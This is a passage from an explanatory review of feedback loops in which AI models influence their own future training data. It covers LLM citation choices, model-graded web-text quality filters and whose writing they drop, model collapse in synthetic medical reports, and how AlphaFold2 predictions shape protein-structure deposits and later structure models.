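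Names and reputations can affect a model's judgement too. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts with and without extra information about the author. An invented CV with weak credentials lowered scores more consistently than an impressive CV or a famous name raised them. The smallest model was the least affected. The detailed results probably overstate the effects, because they report increases for the lowest-scoring abstracts and decreases for the highest-scoring ones, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after almost any change to a prompt.

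In *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Jiangen He gave four models lists of real references with invented male or female author names and asked them to pick the ten most relevant. GPT-4o favored male names when a list had more of one gender than the other, and several models favored the majority gender in at least some lists. No model showed a significant bias when the numbers were equal.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What varied | Main result |
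|---|---|---|---|
| Alemohammad and colleagues | The format and the lack of real names or citation counts | The content of the papers | Models shared favorites, and most cited real papers more often |
| Laurito and colleagues | The research | Whether a person or a model wrote the abstract | Models chose AI-written abstracts more often than people did |
| Sajeva and Merialdo | The title and abstract | Information about the author | Weak credentials lowered scores |
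| He | The papers on offer | The gender of the authors' names | Bias appeared only in unbalanced lists |

### References from memory

People often ask a model for references without giving it a list to choose from. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models this way in four fields and checked 69,557 references against three databases. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of the references had no close match. Of the references that matched, 77.3% to 91.8% were free to read online, compared with about 50% to 55% of published papers overall. The median matched reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields had 50 to 100.

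The comparison with the median paper exaggerates the models' bias, because people also cite popular papers more often. Suppose a field has 90 papers with 10 citations each and 10 papers with 500 each. The median paper has 10 citations, but 85% of human citations go to the papers with 500. The models also had instructions to name prominent work, because the prompts specified either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references.

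Naser also found that when three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, and suggested using this agreement to filter out invented references. Doing so would make reference lists more accurate but probably narrower, since the papers that several models cite are likely to be the best known.

### The same citation, chosen by a person and a model

A fairer comparison uses the papers that human authors cited. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from 2025 language technology conferences and removed each sentence that contained a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title and the section heading, and asked them to write a replacement sentence with the same number of references.

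The models generally chose more popular papers than people did. Their choices typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people chose for the same kind of citation, and the gap was widest when the citation supported a claim. The gap was much smaller when the citation criticized a paper or contrasted it with the citing author's own work, and two models chose less popular papers than people did for these citations. All six models also chose older papers for them, by 1.6 to 3.3 years on average. Critical citations made up 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' citations, compared with 19% of people's.

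Some of this could come from the models' training cutoff, because the conference papers appeared after training ended and cited work too new to be in the training data. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at cited papers old enough to have been in the training data, the age gap was still largest for critical citations. They could also match only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models' references to real publications, compared with 86.7% of the human ones. If models garble the details of obscure papers more often, the matched references will be more popular than the full set. The overall pattern was the same in passages where every model produced a match, but obscure papers could still be missing from those passages.

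Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while the models chose such papers at most 1.6% of the time. A model could therefore point an author to research from outside their usual circle, but also point many authors to the same well-known papers.

### From suggested references to training data

These choices would form a selection loop only if authors kept the models' suggestions in their published papers, and later models learned from those papers and then suggested references themselves. The experiments test neither condition. Liu and colleagues started from published papers, but only to see which references models would have chosen in the human authors' place. Authors might delete a model's suggestions, replace them or add many others.

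Some indirect evidence suggests that models learn from past citations. The models Naser tested invented references more often when the prompt asked for recent work than for foundational work. They also invented references more often in structural engineering (50.1%) than in language processing and AI (26.6%), a field whose papers are widely available online. Naser attributes both differences to how often the relevant papers appear in training data. If that is right, each new citation of a paper makes it slightly easier for a later model to recall.

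Alemohammad and colleagues found that different models share preferences about which papers to cite. The models may have learned these preferences from the papers' citation histories, or they may apply similar criteria for what makes a paper worth citing. The correlation between models was 0.68 for real papers but only 0.20 for model-written ones, which have no citation history. This fits the first explanation, but model-written papers may also differ less clearly from one another, which would lower the correlation too.

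The text of a paper that language models don't cite can still enter a later model's training data, but that data will contain fewer mentions of the paper in other documents.

A loop of this kind would increase popular papers' share of citations only if models favored them by more than their existing lead. Suppose paper A has 60 citations and paper B has 40. If the next 100 citations split in the same proportion, A's share stays at 60%. If they split in proportion to the squares of the two totals, A gets 69 of them and its share rises to 65%, then to 69% after another 100. The comparison with human authors suggests that models favor popular papers more than humans do, at least in one field. How much that changes the literature depends on how many published citations models choose, which these studies did not measure.

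## Training text filtered or written by models

Developers now commonly have one model score papers, web pages and other documents, then train the next model on those that score well. They create this selection loop deliberately, because models trained on selected text do better on many tests.

### How a quality filter works

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents the method for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The developers started from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that they had already cleaned with simpler rules, and took four steps:

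1. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one crawl of the web. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, graded each page's educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict the grades, using 410,000 pages for training and 50,000 for testing.
3. The small classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time.
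4. They kept every page with a rounded score of at least 3.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

To test the result, the developers trained small models on 350 billion tokens from each collection. FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. These are large gains for a change in the data alone, but the tests measure the same kind of knowledge that the filter selects for. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered collection with more conversational text. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. SmolLM2's developers settled on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

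Each decision depends on two models, and the smaller one reproduces Llama's grades imperfectly. At the threshold of 3, its F1 score against those grades was 82%. If precision and recall were equal, it would drop nearly one in five of the pages that Llama would have kept. It can also process only 512 tokens at a time, so a long page may be kept or dropped based on its opening alone.

A filter can improve a model without being good at recognizing quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filters trained on examples of good text work by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble those examples. The best share of text to keep depends on how much computing power is available for training, so no threshold is right for every model.

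### One generation grades for the next

According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), one of the filters for Llama 3's own training data was trained on scores from Llama 2. Llama 3 then graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, and SmolLM2 was trained on those pages. A later version, Llama 3.3, graded 500,000 German web pages for a similar filter, described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026).

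This chain is very close to a closed loop, but there is no evidence of how Llama 2's scores changed Llama 3's training data, which aren't public. It is also unclear whether the first selection affected the second. Finding out would require training two versions of Llama 3 on differently filtered data and comparing the grades they give to the same pages.

FineWeb-Edu's candidates came from web crawls rather than Llama 3's training set, so Llama 3 could still grade any kind of page that Llama 2 had undervalued. As in the arithmetic of fresh candidates, the error would grow only if training without such pages made the next grader worse at recognizing them.

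Grading instructions also spread from one project to another. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages and changes only the language information. In 2024, one team judged English pages by whether they suited a school classroom, and that judgement now affects collections in many languages.

### Whose writing the filters drop

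Earlier filters learned from examples that people chose. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. Scores rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas, every 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or every doubling of home values. Together, these three effects mean that a school in a county 70 points more urban, with 34 points more adults with degrees and homes worth four times as much, would score about nine points higher. All the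 measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter's scores didn't match other measures of quality very well either. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same. For English exam essays, the question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, the filter favored nonfiction over poetry and plays.

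Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested six quality filters and four language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, their version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. When they kept only the top-scoring 10%, 38% of pages by news correspondents remained. Quality scores depend partly on topic, so filtering removes more pages from some occupations than from others.

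The language filters were meant only to find English text, but one was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained names that the filter mistook for another language. Nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over those of organizations, and a country's wealth made no significant difference, so not every result fits the idea that filters favor the powerful.

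Newer filters that learn from a language model's grades also strongly favor some kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more text on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. *Data Caricatures* (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 training collections. Software labelled about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as containing it, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a thirtyfold drop. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in White-aligned English.

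The size of the drop is uncertain because the software makes many mistakes. When people checked a sample from another collection, fewer than half of the labelled texts had features of African American Language. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a filter should remove. Much of the genuine-looking text that remained in that collection, such as song lyrics and posts from corporate accounts imitating the dialect, was also a poor sample of how people talk. Loosening the filter would bring back some of this text along with the real speech.

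Filters for harmful content can add to the losses. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A list of sexual words accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, so even a filter that isn't a model can be skewed. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content they read, though that figure probably exaggerates the error rate because the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

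### Filters for medical text

Developers use the same methods to build medical collections, often from text that has already been filtered. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) starts from three large collections already cleaned by their developers. A classifier picks out the medical pages, reducing each collection to less than 10% of its size. Small models trained to imitate larger ones then score the remaining text on several scales, including educational quality and the density of medical terms.

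*Biomed-Enriched* (2025) adapts the FineWeb-Edu prompt to rate how useful a text would be for teaching college-level biomedical science. It also classifies texts as clinical, biomedical or other. A clinical text must appear to come from a health professional, so a patient's own account of an illness can't qualify. Such accounts would probably also score low for density of medical terms, although they may describe symptoms that doctors don't write down.

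But sorting text this way can also make rare material easier to find, which is one aim of *Biomed-Enriched*. A developer who wanted more case reports could select them directly instead of relying on one general score. Counting how often each disease appears before and after filtering would show which effect is larger.

### A preference for the style of models

Filters respond to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages went from failing to passing, which is a lot for a filter that keeps only 9% of the text.

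The large model that supplies the grades is part of the problem. On 100 pages, its grades averaged 0.77 points higher than those of human raters following the same instructions. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

If an encyclopedic style raises the score, text written by language models should score well. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave an average of 2.23 to documents from SYNTH, a collection written entirely by models, compared with 1.64 for Wikipedia text and 1.21 for ordinary web pages. SYNTH's developers ran this test on only 100 documents from each collection. They had also designed SYNTH for training, so some of its lead may be deserved. DCLM's filter is more directly connected to model-written text, because its examples of good text included instructions and answers generated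 by language models.

Filters may therefore fail to keep out AI text that is less varied than human writing. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared more than two million YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that 35 models wrote about the same videos. Even a mixture of models never matched the diversity of the human comments, but the generated comments held up under the kind of filtering used for training data. (Models' preference for AI-written abstracts in literature reviews could have a similar effect on scientific text.)

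### How rare content disappears

When models train on other models' output, rare content can disappear by chance, even if no filter removes it. This is the simplest form of model collapse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 X-ray reports mentions a certain finding. A model learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 reports, which become the only training data for the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the finding, and then no later model can learn it. If each new model repeats this process, the chance that the finding has disappeared by the fourth round is 69%.

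Models also tend to favor common phrases and cases, which speeds up the loss. Suppose each model mentions the finding only half as often as its training data do. After four rounds, the rate is a sixteenth of the true one. Adding real reports to every round limits the damage. If a share *r* of the training data is real and a model reproduces the finding at *k* times the rate it learned from, the rate in the training data settles at this fraction of the true rate:

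$$q = \frac{r}{1-(1-r)k}$$

With *k* at one half, the finding levels off at 40% of its true rate if 25% of the data is real, at 67% if 50% is real, and at 86% if 75% is real. The formula assumes that the real reports contain the finding at its true rate, which won't hold if a filter has already removed some of those reports.

### Medical models trained on their own output

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this with more than 800,000 synthetic medical reports, notes and images. The first model in each series learned from real data and produced a synthetic dataset. Each later model, up to generation 4, learned only from the dataset produced by the model before it. In the text experiments, every new model started from the same pretrained version, so any decline came from the data.

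When He and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. The sample of reports they checked no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. A larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, which would look like an improvement if one only counted different words, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

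Another series of models wrote reports from real chest X-rays, so only the training reports were synthetic. By generation 4, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. Sensitivity to critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. This rate is probably a share of all reports, since a model that misses 92% of critical findings would falsely reassure far more than 40% of the patients who have one.

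The results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, contradict each other. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images in which the model supposedly reported one rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, while 95.2% of reports also called the image normal. The second analysis may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings. The general loss of sensitivity doesn't depend on this figure, but pneumothorax is a poor example of it.

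In a separate series, models generated X-ray images. Men made up 53% of the patients in the real images and 70% in those from generation 4, and ages became concentrated around 60. Classifiers trained on synthetic images were also worse at finding disease in real ones, and their AUC for lung lesions was 0.13 lower.

He and colleagues tried three remedies: mixing in real data, generating more synthetic data, and filtering. For text, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real reports. The first model's perplexity was about 5.

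| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

More synthetic data increased the damage, while 25% real data prevented most of it on this measure. But the models trained with 25% real data still had a vocabulary of only 43 words when writing, or 93 with filtering. They were much better at following real reports than at writing varied ones. For images, the same share of real data did not reduce the narrowing of ages, and 75% reduced it by only about a quarter.

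Unlike FineWeb-Edu's filter, the one in this experiment kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones, but the most unusual half of the real reports. A single quality threshold would tend to discard unusual reports if the grader underrated them. Filtering also helped with images. Image quality with 25% real data and filtering came close to that with 50% real data and no filtering.

### How much of this happens in hospitals

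He and colleagues describe their set-up as controlled and accelerated. Real hospitals keep their old notes, and clinicians read, correct and sign new ones. Training only on the previous model's uncorrected output is the worst case, as was the intensive care simulation in which clinicians accepted every label.

In one part of the study, two physicians edited 100 AI-generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% from generations 3 and 4. The 57% figure shows how weak the models were to begin with, since few hospitals would keep a tool that needed so much correction. The corrected summaries never went back into training, so the experiment can't show whether having doctors sign off notes would stop the decline, which is the most important question still to test.

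Reviewers probably catch some errors more reliably than others. A doctor may notice a wrong drug in a draft but overlook a subtle finding that the draft doesn't mention, especially when short of time. If the doctor signs the draft, the omission looks like a human judgement that the patient didn't have the finding.

The share of clinical text that models now draft is also uncertain. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use in 2024, and that another 24.7% planned to do so soon. These figures are two years old and count hospitals, not notes. If every hospital were the same size and those 31.5% had used AI for every note, people would still have written more than two thirds of notes, which is between the 50% and 75% mixes in the experiment. A hospital that trains a model on its own recent notes could have a much lower share of human-written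 notes.

In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) warns of a similar decline in medical records but acknowledges that it is speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale. Shih proposes marking AI-assisted entries automatically and keeping records written without AI in a separate store for retraining. The store would hold less data and could preserve the biases of older records. The marks would at least let developers measure how much of their training data came from a model.

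### Traits hidden in generated data

Removing every visible sign of a problem from generated text may not stop a model trained on that text from learning the problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass traits to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a way to test this with bias against particular groups. The researchers delete any generated text that names the group, and a second model removes subtler references. If a student model trained on the remaining text still picks up the bias, the bias must come from patterns spread across that text.

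These experiments used text written by a model, so they don't show that a filter can pass on traits in the same way. A filter doesn't change a document's wording, so it can influence a later model only through which documents it selects. That selection can still favor certain kinds of text, as it did when filters favored Wikipedia's style, but developers can look for this by comparing the documents a filter kept with those it rejected.

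## Protein structures after AlphaFold

Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, also have far more model-generated data than experimental data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Google DeepMind's model AlphaFold2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind released its first large set of predictions in July 2021, and a year later the public database held more than 200 million predictions.

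AlphaFold2 learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. The archive holds about 250,000 entries (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there in order to publish. But solving one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have an experimental structure.

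Those few are not a random sample. According to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), laboratories favor proteins that matter for medicine, crystallize easily, and resemble a protein someone has already solved. They tend to avoid large proteins, proteins embedded in cell membranes, and *disordered* proteins, which have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold2 can affect the PDB data used to train later models by influencing which proteins laboratories study and how they work out the structures. Developers can also train new models directly on AlphaFold2's predictions.

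### What laboratories deposit

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found that deposits continued at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. If predictions had replaced experiments, deposits should have dropped, especially for proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

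Laboratories showed little sign of shifting towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The model gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The average score for the proteins that laboratories solved fell by only one point, while the standard deviation was more than ten. However, an average can hide smaller shifts. Hill and Stein cite Qian, who found that within narrow classes of proteins, laboratories moved away from those that were very well predicted.

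One reason to keep doing experiments is that AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show how the shape changes when a drug binds. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists simply prefer to continue the work they are trained to do.

Mohnen and Gans separated deposits by what they add to the archive. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and measured each one's *coverage*, the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. They then estimated how much more deposits had changed after 2021 for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage:

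| Type of deposit | Estimated effect of full coverage |
|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein already in the archive | +41% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Overall fold never seen in the archive before | −62% |

These figures compare proteins with each other, so they don't mean the PDB grew 41% faster, and they are compatible with the steady total that Hill and Stein found. They also exaggerate the practical difference, because few proteins have coverage near zero. The estimated difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage is 14% for all deposits and 21% for further structures of solved proteins.

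The evidence on proteins that had no structure is weaker. The estimated chance that a fully covered protein would get its first structure in a given year fell by 31%. But Mohnen and Gans also found a significant decline when they repeated the analysis with an imaginary release date in 2016, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold2. They conclude only that first deposits did not rise. That earlier trend could also account for part of the two negative figures in the table.

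If the pattern is real, later models will have more examples of how known proteins change shape and bind to other molecules, which newer models try to predict. They will have fewer examples from unfamiliar protein families than they would otherwise. Mohnen and Gans did not measure whether this makes later models better or worse.

### A decline in novelty that stopped

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 PDB entries. They grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its group more than a year earlier. The average share of novel structures per project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier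 trend had continued.

The change was concentrated in proteins with confident predictions and in papers that cited AlphaFold2. Those papers covered 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers. This difference is weak evidence that AlphaFold2 caused the change, because a laboratory that would have studied an unfamiliar protein anyway now has a good reason to use AlphaFold2 and cite it. Laboratories reopening after the pandemic could also have contributed, but reopening should have affected research on all kinds of protein, and proteins with poor predictions showed little sign of the change.

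This seems to contradict Mohnen and Gans, who found that good predictions were associated with fewer first structures from unfamiliar families. Different definitions of novelty may explain much of the difference. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with one that already has a structure counts as novel at a 70% threshold, but Mohnen and Gans group proteins at 50%, so they would normally place it in a family that already has a structure. They also found that the first structures laboratories still produced had shifted towards proteins with relatives whose structures were already known. Both results could be right if laboratories are studying more proteins that are only moderately novel.

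The studies also use different comparisons and samples. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its past, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that were in a curated database before 2017, so a protein discovered in 2020 could count as novel in the first study but be absent from the second. Applying both definitions to the same deposits would show how much of the disagreement is real.

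### Why AI might narrow science but not this field

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues conclude that scientists who use AI gain influence while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics.

Science as a whole can cover fewer topics even if structural biologists are studying a wider range of proteins. This would happen if AI drew many scientists into the few fields with plenty of data, even if research within each of those fields became more varied.

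AlphaFold2 may also be an unusual tool. Sun and colleagues propose a simple model in which a tool's effect depends on where it helps most. They define its benefit as

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{post}}(z)}{h_{\text{pre}}(z)}$$

where *z* is a project's distance from existing knowledge, and *h* is the chance of success that researchers expect, with the tool (post) and without it (pre). If *r* falls as *z* rises, the tool helps familiar projects most and draws researchers towards them. If *r* rises with *z*, it draws them outwards. Two invented tools show the difference:

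| | Chance of success, familiar protein | Chance of success, unfamiliar protein |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 20% |
| Tool A | 96% (1.2 times as high) | 21% (1.05 times) |
| Tool B | 88% (1.1 times as high) | 40% (2 times) |

An AI tool can make familiar proteins an even better choice to study, or it can make unfamiliar ones more worthwhile. A researcher can pick only one project at a time, so how much the tool helps with one group relative to the other matters more than its average performance. Sun and colleagues argue that AlphaFold2 is more like the second kind of tool.

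AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded protein. Mohnen and Gans found that the model's coverage depends strongly on the number of known related sequences but hardly at all on whether a similar protein already has an experimental structure. AlphaFold2 can therefore help predict the structure of a protein with many known relatives even if none of them has a solved structure, but it helps much less when few relatives are known.

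Other biologists seem to be studying more of the proteins that had no solved structure before AlphaFold. Non-structural papers on these proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved proteins, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). There was no such shift in early drug research. The non-structural papers also add little to structural training data unless someone later solves the protein's structure.

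### Reading X-ray data with a predicted model

AlphaFold2 has had a clearer effect on how laboratories work out structures. About three quarters of the structures that Hill and Stein studied came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record a pattern of spots. To turn the pattern into a picture of the molecule, they need the brightness of each spot and the *phase* of the wave that made it (where the wave was in its cycle when it hit the detector), but the detector records only the brightness.

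The usual solution is *molecular replacement*, which borrows the missing phases from a similar structure:

1. Software turns and shifts the similar structure until the spots it would produce match the measured ones as closely as possible.
2. It calculates the phases that this structure would give.
3. It combines those phases with the measured brightness to make a first map of where the protein's electrons are.
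4. Researchers correct the structure where it doesn't fit the map, recalculate the phases and repeat.

Before AlphaFold2, this method required an experimental structure of a similar protein. Now a predicted structure can take its place. Hill and Stein found that among proteins with no detectable similarity to any solved protein, the share of X-ray structures solved this way rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. For proteins very similar to a solved one, the share rose by only five to seven points, because it was already over 90%.

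Researchers usually report which starting structure they used. By the end of the period, AlphaFold2 had supplied more than half of the reported starting structures for proteins that shared less than 30% of their sequence with any solved protein. For other proteins, it had supplied about 10%.

Starting from a prediction can bias the result. Phases strongly influence the map, so the first map tends to resemble the starting structure even where the real protein differs. Researchers can check for this by leaving out part of the structure and seeing whether the map still shows it. They also set aside a small share of the spots and test how well the finished structure predicts them. The mismatch, called R-free, is lower for better structures.

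Sun and colleagues found that R-free was worse on average for structures from papers that cited AlphaFold2. But those structures also came from lower-resolution data, and the difference disappeared among structures with data of equal resolution. That is good evidence against a large general loss of quality. It is weaker evidence against small errors, because R-free covers the whole structure and hardly changes if a few amino acids are in the wrong place. The starting structure also has the most influence when resolution is low, because there is less evidence to correct it.

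AlphaFold2 makes such errors even when its confidence is high. Hill and Stein cite work by Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. If researchers don't correct such an error, it enters the PDB as an experimental result. A later model could then learn the error as fact, and a test based on that entry would count the model as correct for repeating it.

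How often this happens is unknown. The risk is also older than AI. Before AlphaFold2, more than 98% of reported starting structures came from the PDB itself, and mistakes in those could spread too. Without a predicted starting structure, some proteins would have no experimental structure at all. Hospital records often don't show what a model contributed, but about 90% of PDB structures solved by molecular replacement are listed with their starting structure. Developers could use this information to find the entries that began with a prediction and check whether their errors resemble AlphaFold2's.

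### Training directly on predictions

Almost none of the experimental structures used to train two of AlphaFold2's successors can reflect choices that laboratories made because of AlphaFold2. ByteDance's SeedFold used experimental structures only up to September 30, 2021, about two months after the first large release of predictions (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Apple's SimpleFold used a cutoff of May 2020 (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Structures take a median of 11 months to go from data collection to deposit, and a median of five more to go from deposit to release.

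The predictions themselves have reached both models in large numbers. SeedFold learned from 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as its experimental set:

| Source | Structures | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures from the PDB | 180,540 | 50% |
| Predictions from the AlphaFold database | 3,326,991 | 8% |
| New predictions for proteins from environmental microbes | 23,075,211 | 42% |

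Zhou and colleagues made the new predictions with AlphaFold2's published settings, so nearly all the structures come from one model. But because they drew half of the training examples from the PDB, SeedFold trained on the average experimental structure about 146 times as often as the average predicted one. Keeping real data in the training set is also the usual protection against model collapse.

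Training on predicted structures seems to help. When Zhou and colleagues removed them partway through training, SeedFold quickly became less accurate on single proteins. The finished model beat AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2, on most protein tasks in a benchmark called FoldBench. For example, it correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 53.2% of cases, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Some of this improvement comes from changes to the model's design.

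The benchmark uses experimental structures that laboratories deposited after January 2023, excluding those too similar to the training data. It is a fair test of new structures, but only for the kinds of protein that laboratories manage to solve. A model could be badly wrong about proteins that nobody has solved, and its score would not drop. Hospital data have the same gap when only some patients get a confirming test.

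### What a confidence filter keeps

Developers usually discard predictions with low confidence scores. SeedFold's developers dropped structures from the AlphaFold database that scored below 80. Wang and colleagues used similar cut-offs for SimpleFold, whose largest version learned from about 9 million predicted structures. For predictions from SwissProt, a curated collection of well-studied proteins, they required each protein's scores to average above 85 with a standard deviation below 15. About 270,000 predictions, roughly half of the collection, passed.

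A cut-off based on the average can reject a protein that AlphaFold2 mostly predicts very well. Take three proteins of 300 amino acids each:

| Scores within the protein | Average | Standard deviation | Passes a cut-off of 80 | Passes the SwissProt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 at 88 | 88 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| All 300 at 82 | 82 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 200 at 95 and 100 at 40 | 77 | 26 | No | No |

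The model predicts the third protein's core with more confidence than any part of the other two. The protein fails because it has a long section with low scores, which is typical of a protein with a flexible tail. The filters therefore favor compact proteins that are rigid from end to end. They also favor proteins with many known relatives, because those give AlphaFold2 more evidence. Mohnen and Gans note that coverage is also lower for large proteins and for membrane proteins, which include many drug targets.

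Low confidence scores have different causes, but a filter treats them alike. A low score is appropriate for a disordered section, which has no fixed shape, so a model would learn little that is true from a single predicted shape. But a protein with few known relatives may have a definite shape that AlphaFold2 lacks the evidence to predict. Dropping its prediction keeps a wrong answer out of the next model's training data but also leaves that model with no example of such a protein. The filter also lets through wrong predictions that have high scores.

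Other steps in preparing the data can increase or reduce its variety. Developers group similar proteins and keep one or a few from each group, which stops large families from dominating. SeedFold's proteins from environmental microbes added much more variety, since only about 2 million of the 23 million matched a group in the AlphaFold database. But AFESM, SimpleFold's main source of predictions, consists of 5.12 million groups with at least two members each, so it excludes one-of-a-kind structures. Wang and colleagues took one representative from each group, and about 1.9 million of these, or 37%, passed the confidence filter. For the largest version, they allowed up to ten structures per group, which gives bigger groups more weight again.

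As Mohnen and Gans describe, AlphaFold2 was trained partly on its own predictions for proteins with no experimental structure, filtered to keep the confident ones. Its confidence scores then helped choose the training data for SeedFold and SimpleFold. Published descriptions therefore cover all four links of a selection loop, as they do for Cochrane's classifier. They don't show whether this first filter affected which proteins AlphaFold2 later predicted with confidence. As with Llama 3, finding out would require training a second version, here one trained without its own predictions.

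### Design models that learned from predictions

Training on predicted structures can do serious harm when a task depends on fine detail. Protein designers often start with a shape and need a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it, a task called *inverse folding*. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, collected proteins that had both an experimental structure and a confident AlphaFold2 prediction. They trained the same design models once on each version, then measured the share of amino acids each model got right on other experimental structures.

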